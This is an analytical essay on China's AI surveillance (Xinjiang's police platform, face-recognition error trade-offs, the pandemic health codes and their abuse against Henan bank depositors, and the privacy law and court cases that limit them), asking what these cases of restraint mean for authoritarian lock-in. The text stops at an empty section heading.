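# When authoritarian states restrain their own AI surveillance, and what it means for lock-in

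## How AI surveillance works in an autocracy, and what counts as restraint

AI surveillance is the automated collection and analysis of data about people, such as their faces, movements and messages, to identify, sort or sanction them. Governments of every kind use it, but in an autocracy, courts, elections and newspapers do little to limit what the state does with the results. China, an autocracy, has the largest system in the world. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, puts the number of cameras there at seven hundred million, one for every two citizens, and describes police in command centres watching what software has selected for them.

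The same government has also limited some of its surveillance. It shut down the health codes, the coloured phone codes that determined during the pandemic whether a person could travel or enter a building. Its Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) came into force on 1 November 2021, and further rules have restricted facial recognition since 1 June 2025. Other authoritarian governments have withdrawn or paused similar tools. These decisions seem at odds with the fear of some writers on AI that a regime with good enough surveillance could find every opponent early and so rule indefinitely. That would be a case of lock-in, in which some important feature of the future becomes very unlikely to change for a very long time.

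Weber doubts that AI will keep China's party-state dominant forever, because the people it watches remain inventive and unpredictable. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) adds that public protest in China has kept rising as digital control has deepened, though it allows that surveillance may be suppressing other protests that nobody sees. Both arguments concern how well the technology works. The cases of restraint raise the possibility that autocrats also sometimes choose to watch less than they could. How reassuring that is depends on what they gave up, and judging that requires knowing how the surveillance works.

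### The chain from sensor to sanction

A surveillance system works in four steps. A sensor or an app collects data. Software works out who the data are about. The system adds the result to a file of other facts about the same person. Then an official or an automated rule acts on it.

When everything works, AI surveillance can lead to an arrest within minutes. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, cites a Chinese police newspaper's account of an arrest in Hangzhou. Software matched a man on the street with a known fugitive and alerted the police, who arrested him within 17 minutes. The police were advertising their own system, so this is probably close to its best performance.

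The picture is less flattering in Xinjiang, the western region where the state has subjected some 13 million Turkic Muslims to intensified repression. Human Rights Watch (2019) reverse-engineered the phone app that officials there used to connect to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), the region's central police database. The system tracked people through their phones, vehicles and identity cards, and officials entered further details, from blood type to "religious atmosphere". Much of this needed no face recognition, since an identity card already carries a name. The software then looked for irregularities. If the person buying petrol was not the car's registered owner, the app alerted a nearby official, who chose a reason for the mismatch from a drop-down menu and decided whether the police should investigate. It also raised an alert when someone stayed abroad too long or when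 the system lost track of a phone.

The platform used such signals to generate lists of people for officials to consider for detention. Checkpoints worked with less human involvement. One man told Human Rights Watch that he set off an orange alarm when he walked into a shopping mall a week after his release from detention. The police took him to a station, and when he protested that they had released him because he was innocent, they advised him to stay away from public places. The app's design shows what it prompted officials to do, but it is harder to know how often they ignored the prompts. Only interviews like this one, with people who had left the region, show how the system felt in practice.

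Most of the power of the surveillance chain comes from combining records about a person in one file. Project Sharp Eyes, a national camera programme that began in 2015, also aims to collect what Chinese planners call virtual identities: phone numbers, accounts on the messaging app WeChat, and the hardware addresses of devices. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how authorities combine these with camera images and location data to establish who someone is. Human Rights Watch (2017) reported that earlier police databases could already raise an alert when a person with a home in a city often stayed in a hotel there. Staying in a hotel is legal, and it looks suspicious only when someone links the hotel register to the housing record. A rule that limits only cameras or facial data would therefore still let authorities fill the same file from other sources.

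Newer AI helps the state both search surveillance data and act on it. According to Weber, language models let police search hundreds of thousands of cameras for details such as a person in a green hoodie. In February 2025, Hangzhou announced that it had added the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to its "city brain", a platform that pools the city's data streams, and many local police bureaus made similar announcements that year. In March 2025, the computer maker Lenovo introduced a city-management system that can carry out decisions as well as suggest them. Its first users were the cities of Wuyishan and Yichang, where people still set the goals and approve the crucial decisions. Chinese police have a maxim for this, "digital assistants, not digital deciders". Weber (2025) likewise found in *Data-Centric Authoritarianism* that leaders and their security services still made most public security decisions.

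### Matching a face, and the two ways to get it wrong

Article 19 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025) defines two uses of face recognition. Verification is a one-to-one comparison, such as a hotel checking a guest's face against the photograph on their identity card. Identification is a one-to-many search, such as comparing a passer-by's face, captured by a camera, with many stored faces. Verification usually involves someone who has claimed an identity, whereas identification can work at a distance on people who have not identified themselves and do not know they are being watched, which makes it much more useful for finding a dissident in a crowd.

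In both jobs the software scores how alike two faces are, and somebody has to choose the cut-off for a match, called the decision threshold. In tests by NIST (2019), the US standards agency, any score at or above the threshold counted as a match. A false positive flags a harmless person, and a false negative misses someone the operator was looking for.

Suppose a station camera compares ten passengers with a police watchlist that includes two of them. One of the two scores 0.91 against the stored photograph. The other has pulled down a cap and scores 0.72. One of the eight harmless passengers resembles a wanted man and scores 0.78, while the other seven score below 0.60. With the threshold at 0.70, the police stop both wanted passengers and the lookalike. If they raise it to 0.80, they no longer stop the lookalike, but they also miss the passenger in the cap. No threshold gets all ten right,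 because the lookalike scores higher than the passenger in the cap.

Better software and clearer images move the two groups of scores further apart, which eases the trade-off. Street cameras are unlikely to benefit much, because the image flaws that raise error rates also tend to appear in surveillance footage, as *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) notes.

The operator chooses the threshold according to whether it minds false matches or missed ones more. NIST contrasts an airport gate, where each traveller is expected to be in the system's records, with a casino looking out for compulsive gamblers, where visitors are expected not to be. A police force that fears blame for a missed fugitive has reason to set the threshold low and let harmless people suffer the consequences. Software that scores behaviour instead of faces also flags innocent people. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*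 (2025) gives an example of a strict-looking rule that still flags about 226 of them in a city of a million.

Having an official check each match before acting on it may not solve this. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), a study sponsored by the US Department of Homeland Security, found that how well people catch false matches depends on the algorithm and its security setting. And officials can check matches only if their superiors allow it. Ryan and colleagues note that early versions of the Xinjiang platform wrongly classed some people as high risk while police had orders to follow it without question.

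### Who runs each link in China

At least four kinds of actor handle different parts of AI surveillance in China: the centre (the top party and state leadership), local governments, the police, and firms.

China's central government launches surveillance campaigns, and local governments do most of the buying. *State of Surveillance*, an investigation by the online magazine ChinaFile based on official purchasing notices, found local authorities buying equipment for one centrally ordered project after another. In 2019 alone, it counted purchases in at least 998 counties, a third of the country's total. The *Regulations on the Management of the Public Security Video Imaging Information System* (2025), which the State Council (China's cabinet) put into force on 1 April 2025, write this division of labour into law. Governments at county level and above build the cameras on main roads and squares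 and pay for them from their own budgets. Operators of malls, schools, hospitals and railway stations build the cameras on their premises. The police supervise the whole network and may use its footage.

Local police forces in China answer to the Ministry of Public Security, though Recorded Future's *The Role of US Technology in China's Public Security System* calls them relatively autonomous. Like most Chinese departments, they also answer to their own city or county government. Lin and Wang's *The big data bureau* explains how this dual leadership creates "data islands". A city court may refuse to pass data to the city government, and a city department may be unwilling to share with its provincial superior. By October 2018, 79 cities had set up big data bureaus to make departments pool their data. *Information capacity and social order* (2022) argues that officials who bought high-tech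 platforms were mostly trying to solve this problem, not a shortage of data.

The central government has its own reason to want the data islands joined. Local officials can play down a riot or inflate a success when they report to Beijing, but they cannot edit a camera feed that goes there directly. A local official may therefore welcome a system for keeping order in the county but dread it once Beijing has access. In June 2025 the State Council issued rules requiring government departments at every level to take part in a central data-sharing system, according to Trivium China's *State council releases government data sharing regulations* (2025). The leadership is also wary of its own security agencies. Weber, drawing on the political scientist Minxin Pei, describes how it keeps several of them in competition so that no single one controls what it knows.

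Some firms sell surveillance systems to the state. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned military contractor, developed the Xinjiang platform, and the search company Baidu built a data-processing platform for part of Shanghai's city brain. These suppliers gain when surveillance grows and have little reason to make their systems work with a competitor's. Other firms collect data for themselves, like the zoo that was successfully sued over its use of facial recognition on visitors. They have to weigh convenience against lawsuits and leaks. The state can also reach their data, because a 2017 law obliges every Chinese company to cooperate with the intelligence services. A rule that stops shops from collecting face data therefore also slightly limits what the police can get.

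### Four questions to ask of a restraint

A restraint is a rule or decision by which a regime stops, narrows or gives up a surveillance practice it could have continued. The last condition matters. A camera network that fails because nobody can repair it is no restraint, while one that works and that officials switch off is. Restraints vary enormously in what they amount to, and four questions sort them:

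1. Whom does it bind: the centre, local governments, the police, firms, or only some of these?
2. Which uses does it stop, and which does it leave alone?
3. Does anyone enforce it?
4. Could the regime undo it quietly?

China's camera regulation restricts who can install cameras and where, but no article prevents the police from running street footage against a watchlist. The regulation binds the departments and businesses that run cameras in public places, and anyone else who wants to install one. It bans cameras inside hotel rooms, dormitory rooms, toilets and changing rooms, and it bars private individuals from installing them on the street. The storage rule mostly keeps footage available, since operators must store it for at least 30 days and have to delete it after that only if it has served its purpose.

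The police enforce the regulation and can fine an offending organisation up to 20,000 yuan (about US$2,760). They answer to their own internal supervision and to their superiors. The regulation is a published decree, so its repeal would be visible, but any other law or administrative regulation can override its storage limit.

The camera regulation restrains landlords and voyeurs but does little to restrain the state. Global Voices' *The Chinese lesson on the human rights approach to AI* (2026) finds no restriction on state power in China's AI rules, only company duties that few independent groups can check, and Weber had earlier called state surveillance "legally unconstrained". That is slightly too strong for the camera regulation on paper, because it requires state bodies to keep their requests for footage within their legal duties and camera operators to log who asked for what, and why.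 In practice, though, a mall's security manager may never refuse a police officer.

Restraint can be hard to identify because a capability that disappears from one place may turn up in another. Article 11 of the facial recognition measures encourages organisations that check faces to prefer national channels, such as the state's population database, so that they collect and store fewer faces themselves. If a gym stops keeping face scans, its customers are safer from leaks and from misuse by the gym. But the state has given up nothing, and if the gym now sends its checks through a government service, the central government may learn more than it did before. Although moving a capability restrains whoever lost it, the capability is given up only when nobody in the system can use it without rebuilding it.

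Surveillance is easier to rebuild when the equipment stays in place. Carrozza and colleagues point out that once a government has tied a face recognition network to its national identity database, removing it is politically and logistically difficult, whoever is in power. Data are just as hard to remove. In the cities Lin and Wang studied, departments that ran special platforms, such as the one for Hangzhou's health code, had to upload any new information they gathered to the city's main platform, so closing a special platform would not by itself delete the data from the main one.

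## How China's health codes worked and why they were shut down

Alibaba launched one of the first health codes in Hangzhou on 9 February 2020, and its rival Tencent launched another in Shenzhen the same day, according to CSIS's *China's Novel Health Tracker*. Almost every Chinese city had one by the end of March. The codes ran mainly inside two apps that most people already used, Tencent's WeChat and the payment app Alipay. They became an everyday tool for enforcing "zero-COVID", the policy of stamping out every outbreak through mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns. The government dropped that policy in December 2022, and the codes fell out of use with it. They are a difficult example of restraint because the regime stopped checking the movements of hundreds of millions of people as part of abandoning a disease policy, which is different from deciding to watch people less.

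### How a code got its colour

To get a code, a person registered under their real name and answered questions about symptoms, recent travel and contact with infected people. The national standard covered four kinds of data: identity details, daily health status, places visited, and health records such as test results (Liu 2021, *Seeing Like a State, Enacting Like an Algorithm*).

Much of the data behind the health codes came from records that state bodies already held, as the technology analyst Kendra Schaefer explains in The Ideas Letter's *The State as API*. The three state-owned phone companies could compare phone-mast records to see whether a user had been near a confirmed case. The national railway and the aviation authority supplied travel records from ticket purchases, and health authorities supplied test and vaccination records. Jin (2022) reports in *Experts Suggest Destroying Privacy-Related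 Data as China Ditches Health Code* that the main additions were test results and scans at building entrances.

Software turned this file into a colour. Green allowed free movement. In the early Hangzhou version, yellow could mean seven days at home and red meant two weeks of quarantine, according to Privacy International's *China*. Where cities required regular testing, a code turned yellow automatically once the last negative test was too old, according to Tao, Zhao and Zeuthen's *Red, Yellow, Green*. A guard at the entrance to an office, shop or housing compound checked the phone and let the person in or turned them away. In some places people also had to scan a printed QR code at the door, which added the visit to their record.

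A separate app, the Communications Itinerary Card, covered travel between cities. The central government ran it, while cities and provinces ran most of the health codes. The app used phone signals to work out whether someone had been in a high-risk area in the previous 14 days, a period shortened to seven days in its last months. *China retires major COVID tracking app as virus rules ease* (AFP, via Medical Xpress, 2022) describes people entering their phone numbers to get the green arrow that let them cross a provincial border.

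In early 2021 China's State Council reported that nearly 900 million people had registered for the code and had used it more than 40 billion times. Asia News Network's *Wuxi city destroys Covid-related data to protect privacy* (2023) gives a later figure of more than 60 billion. That is about 67 uses for each of those 900 million people, which is few for a code they had to show at so many doors, so the count probably covers only the national platform, not the many local codes.

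The health code was AI surveillance in the broad sense that it collected and sorted data about people automatically, but it seems to have needed very little software that learns patterns from examples. Checking the date of a test, or comparing a person's travels with a list of outbreak areas, takes only a database and a rule. Face recognition was used mainly at registration, in cities such as Beijing and Shanghai. The system was powerful because it linked each person's records from many organizations and immediately penalized people based on the result.

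The health code system also depended on a lot of human work. Liu, who interviewed 38 users with two assistants in the spring of 2020, found that neighbourhood staff had put up iron fences around open housing estates to create a gate they could guard. Many guards barely looked at the screens, and people got past them with screenshots of old green codes. Others were stricter than the code. A retired teacher who had driven from Harbin to Qingdao had green codes from both cities, but a neighbour reported his out-of-town number plate and officials told him to quarantine. He protested that artificial intelligence had calculated his risk scientifically, but in the end he had to get the city's disease control centre to vouch for him.

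Errors were frequent, especially early on. In March 2020 a student in Tianjin showed his phone to the guard at his own housing compound, and the code was red. He climbed over the wall to get home and appealed by telephone. The code turned green at two in the morning, without explanation. *China's Covid-19 health code*, by Phoebe Zhang, links such cases to officials' fear of losing their jobs over a missed infection. The fear was reasonable, because by May 2022 the party had disciplined more than 4,000 local officials over 51 outbreaks, according to a Bloomberg count cited in *The A4 Movement* (Thornton 2023). Officials under that pressure will accept many false positives to avoid one false negative. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian 2026) treats the code as a clear example of the calibration dilemma, the forced choice between those two kinds of error.

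The police may have had access from the start. The New York Times analysed the software's code in March 2020 and found that it appeared to share information with them, according to the version in The Irish Times' *Coronavirus*. How widely the police used this information is unclear, but a case in Henan province two years later showed that officials could use the code against people who had nothing to do with the virus.

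### The red codes in Henan

On 18 April 2022, four small rural banks in Henan closed their online services, and customers could not withdraw their savings at the counter either. Hundreds of depositors travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money from the regulator. In June, many depositors' health codes turned red. Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* describes a woman in the city whose code turned red on 14 June, along with those of four relatives in her registered household. Other depositors got a red code at home in other provinces when they scanned Zhengzhou's QR code before travelling.

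The depositors complained online and to journalists, and the story made national headlines. The woman's and her relatives' codes turned green again the same day. Using red codes this way was easy to detect because the people affected could see the colour, knew they had not been near an infection, and soon discovered that they were all customers of the same banks.

Zhengzhou's discipline authorities opened an investigation on 17 June and announced the results on 22 June. China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* reports that officials had turned the codes of 1,317 depositors red, 446 of them in Henan and 871 elsewhere. Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin, the head and deputy head of the social governance department in the city's epidemic command centre, made the decision. Feng was also a senior official in the party commission for political and legal affairs, and Zhang led the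 city's Communist Youth League. They had two officials responsible for social stability and health code management, and a deputy manager of Zhengzhou Big Data Development, carry it out.

Feng lost his party and government posts, Zhang received a serious warning and a demotion, and the other three received demerits of varying severity. These penalties were disciplinary, and a Shanghai lawyer told Sixth Tone that any legal liability would depend on a further investigation. The announcement did not explain how officials had obtained a list of the banks' customers.

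The punishments did not end the practice. Yicai Global's *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan's Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again* describes a man who visited the regulator around 27 June and found his code red, without knowing why, after returning home to Jinan, in another province. In July, Sixth Tone reported that red codes were still appearing in depositors' apps.

Schaefer reads the case as a limited local abuse that Beijing punished quickly because it feared damage to trust in epidemic control. That is plausible, though the city's own discipline authorities announced the penalties. The officials only had to change a value at the source, without hacking the system or retraining any software, and every guard who saw the red screen could be expected to treat it as a medical fact.

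### From the bridge banner to the end of the travel card

In March 2022, medical experts gave the State Council a detailed plan for leaving zero-COVID. The Associated Press's *Ignoring experts, China's sudden zero-COVID exit cost lives* (2023) reports that discussion stopped when an outbreak in Shanghai led Xi Jinping, China's leader, to lock the city down. Officials then waited for the Communist Party's congress of 16 to 22 October, where Xi secured a third term.

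Days before the congress opened, a lone protester hung two banners from Sitong Bridge in Beijing. On one, the protester asked for food instead of tests and freedom instead of lockdowns, and on the other, called on Xi to step down. The police soon removed the banners, but images spread online.

The leadership's first steps after the congress were inconsistent. Caixin's *China to Expand Digital Health Code Use for Unified National Platform* (2022) reported that on 9 November the National Health Commission and two other departments published a plan to give every resident a "full-featured electronic health code" by 2025. On 10 November Xi ordered adjustments to the pandemic rules, and a day later the government issued twenty measures that shortened quarantine and redrew risk zones, while insisting that zero-COVID would continue. Local officials did not know whether to open up or lock down, and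 several cities with rising cases locked down again.

On 24 November a fire in a locked-down apartment block in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed at least ten people. Thornton attributes the deaths to exit doors that had been welded shut, which local officials denied. Vigils began on university campuses the next day, and a student in Nanjing held up a blank sheet of A4 paper after her school allegedly took down memorial posters. Crowds copied the gesture on 26 and 27 November in what became the White Paper protests. The protests reached at least 39 cities, and some protesters called on Xi to resign.

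On 30 November Sun Chunlan, the vice-premier in charge of pandemic policy, signalled that the policy was changing by speaking of a "new situation". On 7 December the health authorities announced ten measures that ended most testing requirements, compulsory quarantine in state facilities and the general use of health codes. But on 12 December AFP reported that most people were still using local codes to enter shops and offices. The central government took the travel card offline at midnight that night.

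Political surveillance was tightening in the weeks when disease surveillance ended. Riot police had broken up the protests, and on 28 November the new domestic security chief, Chen Wenqing, convened the party commission that oversees the security forces. The published account of the meeting included a call for action against "hostile forces" and people who disturbed public order. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that the authorities detained or put pressure on some of the protesters and suppressed discussion of the protests while lifting the pandemic rules. After the bridge banner, Beijing's police had also told photocopy shops to register customers under their real names.

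### Why December

The protests were the most visible of several pressures on the leadership. Another was that the virus was escaping control. *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid* (Pei 2023) uses official figures to show that reported infections doubled in the week after 28 October and passed a daily average of 4,000 around the time of the protests. The figures are doubtful because they had fallen during the party congress, when local governments had reason either to tighten controls or to hide cases. But the World Health Organization also judged that the virus was already spreading intensively before the government lifted its restrictions.

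Local governments, which do about 86 per cent of China's public spending and bore most of the cost of testing and quarantine, were also running short of money. Their income from land sales and similar sources fell by nearly 27 per cent in the first eight months of 2022. Pei estimates the extra health spending that year at 229 billion yuan ($33 billion) and thinks local finances were probably the leadership's biggest concern. Manufacturing had shrunk for four months in a row. The founder of Foxconn, whose workers had climbed the fences of a locked-down iPhone factory, warned the leaders in a letter that China could lose its place as the world's factory.

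On 1 December, Xi told Charles Michel, the president of the European Council, that Omicron was less deadly than Delta, according to an EU official quoted by Xu, Jiang and Picheta in *China's Xi acknowledges Covid frustration caused protests and hints at relaxing rules*. A milder variant may have made reopening easier to accept, but it cannot explain the date, because Omicron was already the variant in Shanghai in the spring, when Xi responded with a two-month lockdown. The party congress does more to explain the timing, because any loosening before late October risked an embarrassing wave of infections just as Xi was seeking his third term.

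All of these pressures existed before the fire in Urumqi, and the leadership had already begun easing restrictions with the twenty measures. The protests best explain why the policy then ended so quickly. On 22 November the State Council's pandemic task force was still promising not to change course. On 27 November the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, carried a commentary pledging to hold to zero-COVID, and the next day another commentary under the same pen name left the phrase out. From this and two other clues, Pei infers that Xi decided to end the policy at an unannounced meeting on 27 November. Infections and budgets had been worsening for weeks or months, but the protests had broken out that weekend.

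Pei concludes that the protests turned a gradual exit into a sudden one. Thornton also thinks they affected the timing, but does not call them the main cause. One state employee told the Associated Press that the protests were "the trigger". In the South China Morning Post's *How political and economic pressure led to Beijing's abrupt U-turn on zero-Covid*, a former editor of the party school's newspaper called them a major factor in speeding up the change. The Diplomat's *How Beijing Accidentally Ended the Zero COVID Policy* (2023) puts more weight on the central leadership's failed plan to make changes step by step after the congress.

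The dates don't show how long zero-COVID would have lasted without the protests. Infections were reaching record levels in the same week, so the effects of the protests and the outbreak are hard to separate, and the party has published no account of the decision. The dates also don't show that people forced the state to give up surveillance as such. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe the bridge banners as an attack on the surveillance state, but the slogans Thornton quotes are about tests, lockdowns, lies and the lack of a vote, not the health code. The protesters mostly wanted to leave their homes, and the codes lost their purpose once they could.

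The government also lost little by giving up the travel card. In a Twitter post quoted by AFP, Schaefer wrote that by deleting such apps the government lost only a fast way to keep certain people at home on public safety grounds. Once the controls ended, it could no longer use that excuse anyway.

### What happened to the data

The public could see that guards had stopped checking phones, but could not see the records. A 2021 State Council document had barred officials from using pandemic data for other purposes and told them to destroy the health codes or handle them "properly" afterwards. The PIPL also requires data holders to delete personal data once it has served its purpose.

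The travel card's operators reportedly erased its data when it closed. Guangdong was the first province to follow, in February 2023. It announced that it would destroy all the data from its health code app, and finished two days later, according to South China Morning Post's *What does China plan to do with mountain of personal health code*. On 2 March Wuxi, a city of 7.5 million people near Shanghai, held a ceremony to mark the destruction of what it called a first batch of one billion records, or more than 130 per resident. The records came from testing, contact tracing and the control of imported cases. The city invited outside auditors and notaries to confirm that nobody could restore the data, and it shut down more than 40 apps.

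Gan reports in *Chinese city claims to have destroyed 1 billion pieces of personal data* that CNN could not verify the deletion. Auditors can certify that particular disks were wiped, but it is much harder to prove that no other department kept a copy, and a city's pandemic records passed through many departments. Still, Wuxi had a motive to delete the data. Yan Chunshui, a deputy head of its data bureau, cited preventing leaks and saving storage space. The previous summer, a hacker had offered to sell police-style data on up to a billion Chinese citizens. The data had been left unsecured online for more than a year.

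Other places kept their systems. Shanghai's data centre said in December 2022 that it had no plans to retire the city's code, because it was also useful for other public services. Beijing moved the functions of its code into the city's government services platform, but promised to remove disease-control data promptly. Guizhou province merged its code into a similar platform. A person close to one provincial capital's data system told the South China Morning Post that the pandemic data was unusually complete and would probably end up in a police database.

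In late August 2023, when hardly anyone still needed a health code to enter a building, two legal scholars could still open the apps of all 31 provincial-level regions, including Guangdong's, as Jiang and Zheng (2023) report in *Personal Information Protection and Privacy Policy Compliance of Health Code Apps*. Of the 30 privacy policies they examined, 22 included a promise to delete or anonymise data after a set period, but only two included a promise to tell third parties to do the same. The plan for a multifunctional code by 2025 was still in place, and the code was now meant to give access to each person's medical records.

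It remains unclear what most provinces did with their old records, but the kind of data sharing that fed the codes continues. Writing about three years after the codes fell out of use, Schaefer describes state databases supplying data to other private apps, whose users may never notice. Apps for checking companies draw on government credit records, and online games verify players' ages against the police's national population database.

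### What the shutdown restrained

Ending the health codes was a real restraint, because the state could have kept using them after it gave up on eliminating the virus. It restrained local governments most, since they could no longer confine people by changing the colour of their health code, a power that officials in Zhengzhou had abused. Shops and landlords no longer had to enforce the codes, and the central government gave up the travel card. The police lost little beyond a convenient source of data, because the ten measures were about disease control and did not affect street cameras or police databases.

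The shutdown did more to end one use of the data than to end its collection. Phone companies still know roughly where their customers are, and train and air tickets still carry names. Only the venue scans and test results depended on the pandemic rules, and Guangdong and Wuxi said they had destroyed those records. Thornton argues in *Grid Meets Web* that the pandemic also left the party-state with lasting extra control over neighbourhoods, through the subdistricts and residents' organisations it had given new authority.

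Enforcement was weak. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, told the South China Morning Post that governments no longer had a legal basis for keeping health code data, but that the provision for correcting them "lacks real teeth" because it relies on higher officials to discipline lower ones. When Wuxi deleted its data, it chose the witnesses itself. Public opinion provided some of the oversight that courts might provide elsewhere. Coverage of the Henan case, for example, got codes turned green within a day, but people could object only to abuses they knew about.

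A government could quietly keep the data or pass it to the police, but it could not quietly bring back the checks at the door, since everyone would have to take out their phones again. If an emergency gave it a reason to bring them back openly, it could do so quickly. In 2020 the first codes appeared 17 days after the closure of Wuhan, before there was a national standard or a registered population to build on. Finding the guards, fencing off the housing estates and persuading people to scan would take longer, and persuading people may be harder after 2022.

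## What China's data and facial recognition rules forbid, and whom they bind

When the health codes closed, the main legal ground for deleting their records was the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), which had been in force for thirteen months. It covers almost every organisation in China that handles personal data, and the rules on facial recognition build on it. Firms have to take these rules seriously, but government offices can get around many of them, and the police nearly all.

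### Consent, necessity and the exceptions

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, passed the 74-article PIPL on 20 August 2021. The translation by Creemers and Webster (2021), *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*, uses "handler" for any organisation or individual that decides why and how to use personal data. Supermarkets, tax offices and police bureaus are all handlers.

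A handler needs one of the seven legal grounds listed in Article 13 to use someone's data. If the ground is consent, people must give it knowingly and freely and can withdraw it later, and a firm may not turn away a customer who refuses unless it needs the data to provide the service. The other six grounds, which include carrying out a contract, responding to a public health emergency and fulfilling a statutory duty, do not require consent. Statutory duty is the most useful of these for the state because police can describe most of their work as fulfilling such a duty, whereas a shop has few statutory duties that call for a camera.

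Whatever the legal ground, the handler must have a clear purpose, collect only the data that purpose requires and keep it no longer than necessary. These limits apply to the police too, though they mean little if the police decide for themselves what is necessary.

Faces, religious beliefs, health records, bank accounts and a person's movements count as sensitive data. A handler that relies on consent must ask for it separately and explain why it needs the data. Baker McKenzie's *New rules issued to further regulate application of face recognition technology* (2025) cites a national standard under which separate consent to a face scan requires some active cooperation, such as looking straight into the device. Walking into an area with cameras does not count as consent.

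Street cameras therefore cannot rely on consent, and Article 26 sets a separate rule for them. Anyone who installs a camera or an identification device in a public place must need it for public security and put up a clear sign. The images may be used only for public security unless the person separately consents to another use. A mall that scans shoppers to identify big spenders breaks this rule, but one that scans for known thieves might not. Lee and Zhou, in *FRT Regulation in China*, point out that the article also gives the government's own cameras a legal basis. They doubt that "public security" has any limit, since officials have used facial recognition against people who jaywalk or wear pyjamas in the street.

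Articles 33 to 37 apply the law to state organs, which must stay within the powers, procedures and scope that their duties require. They must also notify people whose data they use, unless a law or an administrative regulation (a decree of the State Council) requires confidentiality or notification would interfere with their duties. In the same circumstances, Article 45 removes a person's right to see and copy the data. Someone on a police watchlist may therefore never find out, which makes the right to have mistakes corrected of little use to them.

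### What a citizen can do against a firm, an agency and the police

Citizens have the most power against firms. Someone who thinks a gym has kept their face scan too long can ask for a copy, an explanation or deletion, and can sue if the gym refuses. If the misuse caused a loss, the gym has to pay compensation unless it can prove it was not at fault. The customer can also complain to the regulator, which has to report back on the outcome. In serious cases regulators can fine a firm up to 50 million yuan (about US$6.9 million) or 5 per cent of its annual revenue, and they can temporarily bar its managers from senior posts. Prosecutors and approved consumer organisations can sue when a firm has harmed many people.

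Some of these rights also seem to be enforceable against local agencies. Article 50, which allows lawsuits over refused requests, makes no exception for state organs, so a resident could at least try to sue a housing bureau that refused to correct a file. Article 24 entitles people to an explanation when an automated decision has a major effect on them. As worded, it covered anyone whose health code turned red by mistake after November 2021.

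The penalties for state organs are much weaker, though. Under Article 68, when a state organ breaks the law, its superiors or the data protection authorities order it to correct the violation and discipline the people responsible. Lee and Zhou read this to mean that a firm faces both civil and administrative liability for misusing data, while a government body faces only administrative liability. If they are right, the state relies on itself to correct its violations.

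Stopping an agency before it starts is also hard. In 2019 Beijing's metro authority announced that it would use facial recognition to sort passengers for security checks. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, objected that it had no authority to do so without a public hearing, and that the system treated every passenger as a potential criminal. She soon lost her account on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. The plan stalled for nearly two years. When the system reached several stations in 2022, it was voluntary, and passengers who uploaded their face data got an express pass. Lao's criticism may have helped bring about that compromise, but the city still linked the face data to vaccination and test results, and in May 2022 it announced that it would link the data to the health code too.

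The police need no consent and can often keep their use of the data secret. Under the *Regulations on the Management of the Public Security Video Imaging Information System*, anyone may report an officer who misuses public cameras. A higher police force or another responsible department then decides what to do about it. Private citizens can view footage only to protect someone's life, health or property, and only if the camera's operator agrees.

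### Facial recognition in the courts

Chinese law on facial recognition developed through disputes between citizens and firms. In April 2019 Guo Bing, who taught law at Zhejiang Sci-Tech University, paid 1,360 yuan for annual passes to Hangzhou Safari Park for himself and his wife. They agreed to enter by fingerprint (Zhang, 2020, *Court orders park to pay compensation*), but the park then changed its gates and required face scans. Guo sued, and was probably the first person in China to do so over facial recognition.

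In November 2020 a district court awarded Guo 1,038 yuan ($158) because the park had unilaterally changed the contract. It found no breach of data protection rules, since Guo had agreed to have his photograph taken when he bought the pass. On 9 April 2021 the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court left the sum unchanged, according to Ma (2021), in *Court upholds ruling in facial recognition case*. But it also held the park liable for using his face data without his consent, reasoning that such data deserved closer scrutiny than most. It did not accept Guo's broader claim that the park's use of the technology was illegal in itself.

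Sixth Tone's *A Professor, a Zoo, and the Future of Facial Recognition in China* reports that five days later, Guo told a seminar that a verdict ordering the deletion of only his own data was "basically a waste of paper" because the park could keep scanning everyone else. The state broadcaster and the Supreme People's Court nevertheless presented the case as one of the ten landmark cases of 2021.

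By then the Supreme People's Court had issued general rules in a judicial interpretation, which tells lower courts how to apply existing law. The interpretation took effect on 1 August 2021 and did not cover earlier scans. Garrigues' *China's Supreme People's Court sets rules for facial recognition technology* describes how it helps people who sue. The company that scanned them has to prove that the scanning was lawful, the court can order it to stop, and plaintiffs who win can recover their lawyers' fees. Courts may also strike out standard contracts in which customers sign away their face data irrevocably.

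The top court's interpretation bars hotels, malls, banks, stations and airports from using facial recognition "in violation of the laws and regulations", so the government can make the scans lawful by issuing a rule that authorises them. IAPP's *China's top court sets limits for private sector facial recognition* (2021) also notes exceptions for public safety and public health emergencies.

The clearest new right belonged to residents of managed housing. If a property manager makes a face scan the only way in, a resident who objects can ask a court to order a reasonable alternative. Gu Cheng, a tenant in Tianjin, tested this right. The building's manager had introduced face scanning in February 2020 and argued that it needed the scans for epidemic control and that the owners' committee had approved them. The district court accepted the epidemic-control argument and dismissed the claim, partly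 because Gu had not shown that anyone had leaked or misused the data.

In May 2022 the Tianjin First Intermediate People's Court reversed that decision on appeal (*顾城、兰州城关物业服务集团有限公司等民事二审民事判决书*, 2022). It ordered the local branch of the management company to delete Gu's face data within five days, give him another way in and pay his lawyer's bill of 6,200 yuan. The company had produced no evidence that epidemic rules required face scanning, and the committee's approval did not bind a resident who objected. Gu's consent when he moved in did not count against him because he had objected several times since.

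The victory was narrow in the same way as Guo's. The court called the system lawful and praised its usefulness during the pandemic, so residents who did not complain could expect to keep using it. Any other resident who wanted a key card would have to ask for one and might have to sue.

### The 2025 measures, article by article

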